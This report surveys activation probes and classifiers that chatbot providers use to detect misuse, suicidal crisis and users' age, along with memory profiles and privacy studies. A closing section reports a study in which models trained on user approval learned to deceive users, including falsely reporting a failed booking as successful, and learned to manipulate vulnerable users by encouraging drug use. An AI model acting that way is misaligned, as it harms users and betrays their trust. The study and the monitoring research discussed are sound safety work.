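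The probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory of 128 numbers, so each score can depend on earlier messages. It has separate thresholds for the user's requests and the model's assistance, so an alert describes either the user or the model, depending on which threshold was crossed. If the score drops again when Beam declines, the software can let the refusal through.

Alfano and colleagues tested the value of chunk labels by comparing their probes with otherwise identical ones trained with one label per rollout. They scored both kinds on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, counting only performance at false positive rates up to 10%. In one of three comparisons, chunk labels raised the score from 0.64 to 0.90 for requests and from 0.61 to 0.86 for assistance. The probe with one label per rollout was slightly better at telling whether a rollout contained any harm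 (0.96 compared with 0.95). A monitor that is excellent at finding bad conversations can therefore still be poor evidence of who did what in them.

Even with chunk labels, the Iris probe does not fully separate harmful chunks from harmless ones. It flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in rollouts that also contained harmful ones, but only 0.8% of chunks in entirely harmless rollouts. Some of these flags may be correct, since a manual check found that many of the chunks did appear harmful. In about a tenth of harmful rollouts, the first alert came before the first chunk labelled harmful.

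Even when a probe correctly flags a request, the alert doesn't establish the user's intent. Under Reflection AI's policy, scanning a network or testing its defences is harmful only if the purpose is malicious. A consultant with a signed contract to do this work and an attacker might type the same sentence. The probe can use whatever the conversation reveals about the purpose, but it can't be used to verify that a contract exists.

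### How well the Iris probe works

Alfano and colleagues compared the probe with text monitors, including Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They set each to flag at most 5% of harmless rollouts in a validation set, then tested them on other data.

| Measure | Iris probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
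| Harmful rollouts detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless rollouts flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Harmless coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The two methods differed greatly in locating harm within a rollout, but were nearly equal in detecting whether a rollout contained any. The comparison also favours the probe, because it was trained on labels from the same process that produced the test labels, while Kimi K3 got only a written policy and one attempt per chunk. On 3,217 real coding sessions, the probe raised about 18 false alarms and Kimi K3 raised one, though Kimi K3 judged whole sessions at once. Text monitors also did better on isolated requests when the researchers allowed few false alarms.

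The probe's advantage is that it can act while the model is still writing. When Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks by an automated red-teaming agent against Beam, the share of attempts that succeeded without an alert fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had no feedback from the probe, so the result doesn't show how well the probe would withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

The researchers also measured how much the probe slowed the graphics chips that serve such models. With 64 simultaneous users and four chips, output fell by 4.8% when the probe shared a chip with the model, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth chip reduced the loss to 0.6%, but output per chip was then about 20% lower.

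### From a score to a stopped answer

A company that wants to run such a probe needs software to collect the right activations and act on the result. Khatri's library Undercurrent, which supplied the toxicity example above, shows how little has to be specified. A configuration in its style might read:

```
name: misuse_check
layers: 20
position: "prompt[-1]"
probe_type: misuse_linear
execution_mode: inline
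```

The position `prompt[-1]` is the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, while `generated[*]` covers every token of the answer. The choice helps determine whether the score reflects the request or the reply. The layer may matter less. Khatri's toxicity probes did slightly worse at the first layer of GPT-2 than elsewhere, but the differences among the later layers tested were within the margin of error. Anthropic, however, got its best results from using all layers.

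In inline mode, the model pauses until the probe finishes. When Khatri tested an insult, the probe flagged it while GPT-2 was still processing the prompt, and the software stopped the answer after one token, a line break. An operator can set a time limit for the probe and choose whether the software continues or blocks the answer if the probe exceeds it. If the software blocks the answer, the user may mistake a technical fault for an accusation.

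When the probe runs in the background instead, activations wait for it in a queue. If the queue fills, the software by default discards the oldest ones. In a test with a deliberately slow probe, the software lost about half of the activations, although it counted every loss. A dashboard built on the probe's scores might therefore miss part of each conversation.

The software also has to keep users' data separate. A busy server processes tokens from many people's conversations in one batch, and their order changes at every step. Each time, Undercurrent recalculates which row of activations belongs to which request, and it raises an error if it finds a request it doesn't recognise. A mistake here could attach one person's misuse score to another person's account. Khatri still describes this part of the library as experimental.

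Operators can set filters that hide or delete chosen fields before the results leave the server. Deleting the prompt keeps its wording private, but it also removes the evidence needed to contest a misuse score. A user whose question about the Equifax breach received a high score could no longer show what they had asked.

### Changing the label

In the formula for training Anthropic's probe, only y specifies what the probe should detect. Setting y to 1 for harmful exchanges produces a misuse probe. If y were instead 1 for exchanges in which the user is frustrated, or under 18, or a woman, the same procedure would produce a probe for mood, age or gender. The activations, weights and threshold would have the same form, so the operator would only have to replace `misuse_linear` in the configuration above with the name of the new probe. The blocking, logging and alerts would work without modification.

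Developers already change labels in this way. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes for cheating by the model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent and human staff. Both examples concern the model's conduct, but the technique does not limit the labels to that.

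The old probe's accuracy would not carry over to the new one. Probes for demographic traits did poorly on most real conversations, and a reading of Claude's emotion vectors can reflect Claude's tone or a fictional character's fear rather than the user's feelings. Chunk labels could solve part of that problem, since a probe trained with them learns to distinguish what the user wrote from what the model wrote. A technique that makes misuse monitoring fairer could therefore also make mood monitoring more accurate.

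An operator would also need suitable training data, which companies that build safety probes already collect. More than half of the conversations used to train the Iris probe came from deployments. Google's researchers used samples of user traffic, with personal details removed, as examples of harmless prompts. Labelling such data by mood would take another pass by a language model. Alfano and colleagues hope to eliminate even this step with probes that accept a description of the behaviour to detect, so that nobody has to train a new probe for each policy.

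Outsiders would find the change hard to notice. Undercurrent's configuration file is designed for review, and it shows an auditor which layers and tokens a probe uses. But the file's only indication of what the probe detects is its name, and a probe called `misuse_check` could detect anything. To check, the auditor would have to see the training labels or test the probe on known examples.

### How long a safety score lasts

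A monitor that only blocks answers needs to store very little. Anthropic's monitor keeps a single running number between tokens, and Anthropic says activations are normally "used, then discarded". The software could also delete the number when the exchange ends.

Other safety tasks require keeping records for longer. Engineers need scores alongside the text to measure false alarms, and a person who disputes a block needs a record of it. Finding repeat offenders requires scores linked to accounts. Kramár and colleagues do not expect probes to stop determined attackers, and suggest combining them with user-level measures.

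Cunningham and colleagues, Kramár and colleagues and Alfano and colleagues report the accuracy and cost of these systems, but not how long companies keep the scores. Deleting a conversation doesn't technically require deleting its score, so a company could delete every conversation within a day and keep the scores for years.

The same gap can arise under "zero data retention", where a provider agrees not to store a business customer's prompts and the model's answers. Whether this covers safety scores depends on how the contract defines the customer's data. A score is inferred from the prompt but is not part of it, so a provider that kept only "account 4417, cyber misuse, 0.93" might still comply with a promise that mentions only prompts and answers. To rule this out, the contract would have to cover classifier results and other inferred data, and state whether flagged exchanges are an exception.

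Providers can also limit who sees the conversations. The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026) reports on Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI introduced to detect misuse while protecting customer data and sensitive conversations. Such systems can keep the text from employees, but any alert they send with an account number still reveals something about what the customer was doing.

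### False accusations and prevented harm

The harm that these probes are meant to prevent has become more likely. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Alfano and colleagues link AI models to a general rise in cyberattacks in October 2026. The evidence that probes help comes from red-teaming and recorded attacks, and the three research teams report no real attack that a probe prevented. Still, a safeguard that blocks most attempts in such tests probably stops some real ones, and it makes others slower and more expensive.

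If an alert only ends one answer, a mistake does the user little harm. A chemist might have to rephrase a question or look elsewhere. At Anthropic's rate of 500 flags per million exchanges, this inconvenience seems acceptable if it makes help with a biological or chemical weapon harder to get, even if most of the flags are wrong, as is common when detecting something rare.

False alarms matter more if alerts accumulate on a user's record. The Iris probe flagged 0.56% of harmless coding sessions, so a programmer with 500 harmless sessions a year would collect about three false alarms on average. Someone who works in computer security would probably collect many more. A rule that suspended accounts after three alerts would therefore suspend some innocent heavy users, especially security professionals. Requiring a person to read the flagged exchanges before any suspension would catch many of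 these mistakes, but only if the company had kept the text.

Reusing safety scores for other purposes would further reduce users' privacy without preventing any more attacks. A misuse score could influence which customers a sales team approaches, or an insurer might want to buy it. There is no evidence that Anthropic, Google or Reflection AI has used its scores in this way. The case for scanning everyone depends on the severity of the harm, so it does not extend to a frustration score produced by the same software. An operator can keep safety monitoring separate from other uses by storing safety scores apart from product analytics, deleting those that led to no action, and allowing a new probe on live traffic only after someone outside the product team has checked what it was trained to detect.

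## Detecting users at risk: suicidal crisis and age

Crisis detection is meant to protect the user, unlike misuse monitoring, which protects other people from the user. A chatbot's operator may be the only one able to help. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but kept them from her therapist, parents and best friend. But a suicide-risk score is among the most sensitive things a company can record about someone. Because few users are at risk in any given week, even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags.

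### How many users show signs of crisis

According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at one time searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for self-harm or distress. The company published its first estimates of how common such conversations are in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*.

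| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the shares can't be added up. In the row on suicide, the figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

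OpenAI first wrote detailed guides to what counts as a sign of each problem and had mental health experts review them. It then estimated how often the signs appeared in real traffic. It calls the results initial and warns that later ones may not be comparable. It did not publish the detector's error rates, and for something this rare they could change the result completely. Suppose that a detector catches 95% of the users who show signs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. If it flagged 0.15% of all users, the true share would be only a third of that:

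(0.0015 − 0.001) / (0.95 − 0.001) ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05%

OpenAI may have corrected for such errors, but it doesn't describe any correction. The estimates are also about what people wrote, which isn't a diagnosis, and someone in danger may write nothing about it.

ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. If the shares had stayed the same, about 1.5 million people a week would show signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's announcements about crisis detection in April and May 2026 don't update the shares. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports figures on teenagers that OpenAI published in October, but these are about time spent, such as the less than 2% of teenagers who used the chatbot for more than three hours straight.

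### What happens after an alarm

The mildest responses take place within the conversation. ChatGPT shows the number of a local crisis line and encourages the user to contact a professional or someone they trust. In September 2025, OpenAI began passing conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which the company said followed its safety guidelines more consistently (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). If the system flags a user by mistake, the user gets an unnecessarily careful answer, but no one else is told.

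Other responses involve more people. Parents who have linked their account to their teenager's can receive an alert about possible acute distress, and in August 2026 OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) added alerts about eating disorders. Adults can nominate a friend or relative through a feature that OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes step by step:

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
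2. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
3. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case, if possible within an hour.
4. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message that self-harm came up, without any of the chat.

The reviewers can stop a false alarm from reaching the contact, but the user has already received the warning by then.

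In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that it does notify the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people.

Some detections also leave a record. Since May 2026, a model has written "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. A question about medicines might then get a more cautious answer because of what the user wrote last week. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 39% in tests of suicide and self-harm cases spread over several conversations. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, but a small number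 could still be seriously wrong. OpenAI keeps them "only for a limited time" and does not use them for general personalisation, but the announcement doesn't specify the period or mention any way for users to see or correct them.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

OpenAI compares its problem to testing for a rare disease, where an accurate test can still flag more healthy people than sick ones. If p is the share of users at risk, d the share of them that the detector catches and f its false positive rate, then

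share of alarms that are right = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose 150 of 100,000 users (0.15%) are at risk and a detector catches 95% of them. The 95% detection rate is illustrative, not OpenAI's.

| | 5% false positive rate | 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | about 142 | about 142 |
| False alarms | about 4,990 | about 100 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 2.8% | 59% |

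Catching every user at risk would raise the first share only to 2.9%. For more than half of the alarms to be right, the false positive rate has to be below about 0.14%. Classifiers can also miss dangerous content. OpenAI explained in August 2025 that some content had got through because a classifier underestimated its severity, and that the company was adjusting the thresholds. A lower threshold catches more people in danger, but it also raises the false positive rate.

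How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what each alarm triggers. It seems reasonable to show a crisis line to 35 people who don't need it for each person who might. Alerts to parents need a second check, because 35 mistaken messages for each correct one seems too many. Suppose that human reviewers confirm 90% of the true alarms and mistakenly confirm 5% of the false ones. With the 5% detector, they would send about 128 justified alerts and 250 unjustified ones. With the 0.1% detector, they would send the same number of justified alerts but only about five unjustified ones.

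With a billion weekly users, even the better detector would raise about 2.4 million alarms a week, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take around 5,000 people working full time. The summary of the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. A company that cannot review every alarm has to either send fewer cases to human reviewers, and so miss more users in danger, or let software make more of the decisions.

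The same arithmetic applies to any record that labels a person as vulnerable. With the 5% detector, a database column called "suicide risk" would be wrong about 97 of every 100 people marked in it, and someone reading the column could not tell. Repeated screening increases the number of people wrongly flagged. If a detector checks everyone weekly and its errors are independent, a 0.1% false positive rate means that, over a year, it will flag at least once about 5% of the people who were never at risk, and a 5% rate means it will flag 93% of them. In practice, the detector would probably keep wrongly flagging the same people, such as crime writers, nurses and the recently bereaved.

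Correct labels also go out of date, because a person who was suicidal in March may be well by June. An operator that needs to keep a label should record its date and the detector's error rate with it, and set a date for deletion. The label may count as health data under European law, and a list of vulnerable people would be useful to anyone who wanted to exploit them.

### A test of the parental alerts

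The best outside evidence on missed alarms comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media. Its testers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teen mode launched in August 2026. They explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked teen accounts, and no parent account received an alert. Geoffrey Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that some of these conversations lasted up to an hour. The testers received four alerts in all, each for an account with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics.

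OpenAI objected that the alerts can take several hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too early. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked long enough and none of them had produced a prompt alert, according to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The delay may explain some of the failures, but a parent who links an account during a crisis would still have no working alerts at first.

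The institute suspects that alerts depend on an account's history more than on the severity of what a teenager writes. Waiting for several signs would be a sensible way to reduce false alarms, but it would miss a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time. The test can't show whether OpenAI balanced false and missed alarms well, because the testers looked only for missed ones.

For prompts that clinicians thought required a crisis resource, the share of ChatGPT's answers that named a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it. But ChatGPT encouraged teenagers more often to talk to a trusted adult.

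### Estimating a user's age

ChatGPT's teen mode applies to users who give an age between 13 and 17 and to those whom OpenAI's software estimates to be under 18. The company's *Our approach to age prediction* lists these signals: the account's age, its usual times of activity, usage patterns and the user's stated age. *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page, adds general topics of conversation. An estimate can override the date of birth a user entered at sign-up. Restrictions in teen mode include stricter limits on sexual and violent content and no advertising.

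The help page describes the prediction as imperfect but gives no error rate. The Wall Street Journal reported that the system had classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, a figure that The Decoder and Sherwood News repeat. The Decoder puts the number of weekly users under 18 at about 100 million. If the 12% rate applied to all of them, about 12 million minors would be using the adult version. There is no published rate for adults misclassified as minors, though TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that more than a few adult subscribers were placed in teen mode.

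False alarms are a smaller problem in age detection than in suicide detection because minors are far more common than users in crisis. If a tenth of users are under 18, and a detector catches 88% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of adults, about two thirds of the accounts it puts in teen mode will belong to minors. With the same 5% false positive rate, fewer than 3% of the suicide alarms were correct.

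Adults can appeal through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a photo of an identity document or, in Italy, possibly both. Persona deletes these within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. After a successful check, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops predicting the user's age. Users can also object by email to the use of their data for age prediction. But not every account has access to verification, and adults who use it have to give Persona much more sensitive information than OpenAI's guess about their age.

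Fowler's colleagues also tested whether the software would detect teenagers on accounts registered to adults. Over a week, they sent about 1,000 prompts that mentioned topics such as puberty and middle-school homework, and later stated repeatedly that they were 13. The chat model used the stated age in its answers, one of which began "At 13, people can also be". But the separate system that assigns accounts did not move them out of the adult version, at least not within a week.

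### Text, behaviour and activations

Crisis detection in ChatGPT uses the content of conversations. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. Age prediction relies mainly on behaviour and partly on the topics of conversation. Long sessions trigger break reminders. OpenAI counts it as a success that nearly half of the teenagers who saw one stopped within five minutes, but without a comparison group it is unclear how many would have stopped anyway.

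None of these descriptions mentions activations. OpenAI says it detects violence and other harmful activity using classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching (which recognises copies of known files), blocklists and "other monitoring systems". Those other systems could include probes, which the company already uses to monitor its own AI agents, but there is no evidence that it uses them to detect distress.

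A probe could serve as a first filter, as in Anthropic's system for dangerous requests, although the accuracy of a weapons probe wouldn't apply to suicide risk. The emotion vectors that reacted to a dangerous dose of Tylenol suggest that activations respond to danger even when the user sounds cheerful. A language model reading the message could notice the dose too, so the probe's advantage would be that it is cheaper to run and faster.

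Probes look less promising for detecting age. They did poorly on most real conversations, and a text search is enough if a user writes "I'm 13".

### Laws that require detection

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It covers systems that simulate a sustained human relationship, for instance by remembering earlier conversations and asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and must refer users who express them to a crisis service. They must also regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

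California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and to publish its details. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they made such referrals and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. Operators must use evidence-based measurement methods and leave personal information out of the reports. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. For users the operator knows to be minors, the law also requires break reminders and limits on sexual content.

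Legislators wrote both laws with companion apps in mind, and it is debatable whether they cover a general assistant like ChatGPT. Neither law requires a particular detection technique. An operator can comply by reading text, because the requirements depend on what a user expresses, not on a hidden state that a probe might infer.

California's count of referrals will be hard to interpret without error rates. In the example of 100,000 users, the detector with a 5% false positive rate would produce about 5,130 referrals and the one with a 0.1% rate about 240, for the same number of people at risk. A company that reported twenty times as many referrals as its competitor might have more users in crisis or a worse detector. The laws penalise operators for failing to refer people but not for referring too many, which encourages them to set low thresholds.

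California legislators have considered a bill that would go further by introducing "crisis interruption pauses" for companion chatbots. In *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis of the bill for an April hearing, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cite cases in which such chatbots appear to have worsened delusions or contributed to suicides. A pause could break a harmful exchange, but one triggered by mistake would cut off a user who was sad but not in crisis.

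### Whether companies should have a duty to look

The legislatures of New York and California have accepted that companies should look for signs that a user may be suicidal. The Youth AI Safety Institute goes further and wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until its protections work. Cases like Rottenberg's support a duty to look for these signs, because people may tell a chatbot what they tell nobody else. Companies that already scan every conversation for help with weapons also can't easily claim that scanning for suicidal intent is impractical.

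The main argument against alerting parents or the authorities is privacy, which OpenAI cited when it declined to refer self-harm cases to the police. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person. If they expect it to alert someone, they may stop mentioning suicide, and then they won't see a crisis line. No one knows how many would do this. Trusted Contact reduces this risk for adults, who choose whether to take part and whom to name, but teenagers whose parents receive alerts have less choice.

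A court could order a company to hand over stored flags, and a life insurer would have an obvious interest in them, although there is no evidence that any insurer has obtained such data. Error rates may also differ between groups, because expressions of despair vary between languages and cultures, and a joke in one dialect can look like a threat in another. OpenAI consulted clinicians who have practised in 60 countries, but its estimates do not show error rates by language or region. If the same share of two groups were at risk, but the false positive rate were 0.1% for one and 0.5% for the other, 59% of alarms would be correct in the first group and 22% in the second.

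These objections apply most strongly to alerting other people and keeping records. They apply much less to showing the user a crisis line, which both state laws require. An operator can show one without attaching a score to anyone's account, and a simple counter would be enough for California's annual total.

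## From stored profile to influence: ChatGPT's memory and experiments on manipulation

ChatGPT's memory feature already keeps profiles of users. These profiles are text, not activation scores, but they are the closest thing to a stored user model that outsiders have examined at a major chatbot company.

### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 memory entries from real ChatGPT accounts. Its data came from 80 people, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, who had requested their ChatGPT records and donated them. The GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, lets people demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Each participant had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Nearly all lived in Europe or the United States, and 58 were men. Only 65 had any memory entries.

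When ChatGPT saves a memory, it calls an internal tool named "bio", and the exported records include these calls. The researchers searched for the tool's confirmation messages and traced each one back to the saved text and the user message that prompted it. The entries came from 1,058 conversations containing almost 23,000 user messages, so ChatGPT saved something after about one in eleven user messages in these conversations.

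To find out who initiated each entry, the researchers searched the users' messages for terms such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory". Only 84 messages (4%) contained one, and the researchers attributed the other 96% of entries to ChatGPT. That figure is probably too high, because the terms the paper lists don't cover requests such as "keep this in mind" and are in English, while 30 of the 65 people wrote mostly in other languages. But even if the search missed four out of five requests, ChatGPT would still have initiated about 80% of the entries.

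GPT-4o then labelled what the entries contained.

| Content | Share of entries | Share of people with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 28% | 91% |
| Special category data, such as health or religion | 7% | 54% |
| Psychological information | 52% | 97% |

The figures in the first two rows are rough. Two researchers labelled 100 entries by hand and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with GPT-4o only 74%. The 28% may also be too low under the GDPR, which defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. That could include almost everything in a user's account. Health was the most common sensitive subject, and 35% of people had an entry about it. According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT was trained not to remember sensitive details unless asked.

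The third row is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers counted any reference to a mental state, including wishes and preferences, which appeared in 73% of the psychological entries. One entry was counted because a user had compared their hair to a basket of bananas. Some entries were intimate, though, such as one recording that a user felt lonely at times despite having friends and family.

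GPT-4o classified 77% of the entries as stated or paraphrased in the user's history, 14% as following logically from it, and 9% as having weak or no support. For example, after one person wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved that they liked Nirvana. Some of the unsupported entries may be correct, since they came from uploaded files that were not in GPT-4o's input. The study's headline figure, that 84% of memories are grounded in what users said, is based on word overlap with the whole history, which is a weaker test.

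Dash and colleagues also trained open models to predict what ChatGPT would save from a message and to suggest a less personal wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" became "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on about 36 messages, GPT-4o rated at least 94% of the new versions as less revealing. The rewording removes the statement about the user but keeps the topic. An operator that logged topics by account would still have a record that the user asked about cannabis, and Neplenbroek and colleagues found that topics can serve as proxies for traits.

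### What OpenAI has changed

The entries in the study come from the first version of memory, in which ChatGPT wrote entries during conversations. In April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the system also began to draw on all of a user's past conversations. In the third version, introduced in June 2026, a background process goes through many conversations and keeps revising what ChatGPT remembers, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. If a note records that someone is going to Singapore in July, the process changes it after the trip to record that they went.

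This makes the 96% figure out of date, but the change hardly benefits users. The older system reacted to a particular message, and a user could ask for a particular entry, whereas the new one does not depend on requests.

Users can read, correct and delete a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes limits to these controls. The summary may leave out details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary". The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but does not delete the source. Deleting a chat may not delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it, so a user who wants to remove a fact has to find everywhere it appears, including files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Turning memory off does not stop what OpenAI describes as limited safety uses in rare, high-risk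 situations.

ChatGPT can also list sources under an answer, such as an old chat or email that influenced it, although the list may be incomplete. Many companies that profile their customers offer weaker controls than these.

### A sentence and a score

Suppose ChatGPT's memory contains the note "User is anxious about money", and a probe scores the same person 0.83 for financial anxiety. No provider is known to keep such probe scores.

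| | Memory entry | Activation score |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A sentence | A number |
| Visible to the user | Usually, in the settings | Only if the operator builds a display |
| Evidence | Often a past chat | Thousands of numbers and weights |
| Correction | Edit or delete it | None, unless the operator provides a way |
| Effect on answers | The model reads it as context | None, until software acts on it |

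Someone who reads the sentence can object that they were asking on behalf of their sister. To object to the score, they would have to know that the probe exists, which conversations it was trained on and what the operator does with scores above 0.8. They would learn very little from the weights, even if the operator disclosed them in full.

Memory could also make activation scores more accurate. Transluce's decoders, described earlier, recovered users' traits from a hidden instruction placed before the user's question. ChatGPT's memory similarly adds remembered text that the model processes before answering. A chat about soup may reveal almost nothing about a person, but if the memory records that they are retired and recently widowed, a probe could detect that from the activations. An operator with access to the memory wouldn't need a probe to learn this, but a product team that could see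 only the scores would indirectly receive information from the memory.

### What people think a chatbot can infer

People can protect themselves from unwanted inferences only if they can guess what a message reveals. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested how well 240 adults in the United States could do this. Each participant read four short comments from a collection of artificial posts. Each comment allowed a language model to infer one of eight attributes, such as age, occupation or place of birth. Participants rated how likely the model was to infer each attribute, from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

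A rating of "likely" or "very likely" for the right attribute counted as correct, so choosing randomly among the five ratings would score 0.40 on average. The participants scored 0.48. They recognised 67% of the comments that revealed a location but only 21% of those that revealed an occupation. Of the participants, 8% got all four right and 14% got none. People who used chatbots daily did no better than those who rarely used them.

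The researchers then revealed the attribute and asked participants to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it. This worked for 28% of the participants' rewrites, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. Most people reworded the comment but left the clue in place. One participant deleted the phrase about careers but kept "MBA". Another hid the type of degree by changing "MBA felt right" to "Getting my degree felt right".

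The comments were artificial and described nobody in the study, so participants may have taken less care than they would with their own secrets. They also knew that each comment might reveal something, which probably made them more suspicious than people are in ordinary chats. These two effects are opposite, and the study can't show which is larger.

Activation probes would make the guessing harder. The participants only had to consider what a reader could conclude from the words, but a probe may rely on incidental features such as punctuation, and someone rewriting a message has no way to know which of those features matter.

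### Which inferences people accept

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), eighteen regular ChatGPT users loaded their own chat histories into a tool that extracted facts from their messages and inferred things about them from those facts. For instance, the tool might infer that someone who asks for help with a sick-leave email and promises to finish a client's work that evening feels pressure to work while ill. The participants rated 215 such inferences. They chose about half, and the tool added others that it flagged as especially sensitive.

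The 18 participants were more curious than upset. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and they rated 77% of the inferences as accurate. One compared the tool to a journal. However, 14 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for the 23 inferences that participants found both intrusive and surprising. They objected more to how the system could have inferred this information than to the information itself.

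Participants considered 166 of the inferences accurate but thought 23 of those were of no use to the system. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no reason for it to remember anything about family. Other inferences were wrong, such as one that treated a job description the user had pasted in as a description of the user.

What mattered most was who would use the inference and for what:

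| Recipient and use | Average comfort (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers, to show relevant ads | 2.58 |
| Outside tools, to act on the user's behalf | 2.34 |

Several participants reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the platform but not with the others. They were most protective of inferences about relationships and least protective of those about interests.

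The participants wanted to correct false inferences, keep accurate ones from being passed on, and let temporary ones expire. They also wanted to see which messages an inference came from. ChatGPT's memory settings offer some of these controls. An operator could attach the same controls to activation scores, but would first have to tell people that the scores exist, and it would be difficult to show which messages a score came from. The operator could list the tokens that influenced the score, but the list may not explain much.

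The study had 18 participants, all in the United States and most of them very familiar with AI, so the averages could easily differ in the wider population. The participants also knew that researchers had produced the inferences for a study. They might have been less relaxed about finding the same list in a company's database.

### Training a model on users' approval

If a company trains a model to win users' approval, the model may learn to exploit what it can tell about them, even if no one at the company intends this. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

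They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users played by another language model, which also rated its answers. The researchers then trained the model on the conversations with the best and worst ratings, using a method designed for thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and started the next round with the updated model. They did this in four settings, and harmful behaviour emerged in all of them:

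- When users talked about a problem such as drug use, the model learned to encourage it.
- When a booking failed, it learned to tell the user that the booking had succeeded.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks.
- When users asked political questions, it learned to agree with even extreme views.

In these runs, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially for people seeking help with an addiction. The researchers therefore reran the first setting with a mixed population, in which most users gave good ratings to sound advice and a minority rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. The background text described the minority as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while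 giving the rest appropriate advice.

A simplified calculation explains why. Let a good rating count as +1 and a bad one as −1, and let p be the share of users who reward encouragement. A model that gives everyone sound advice earns an average of

(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

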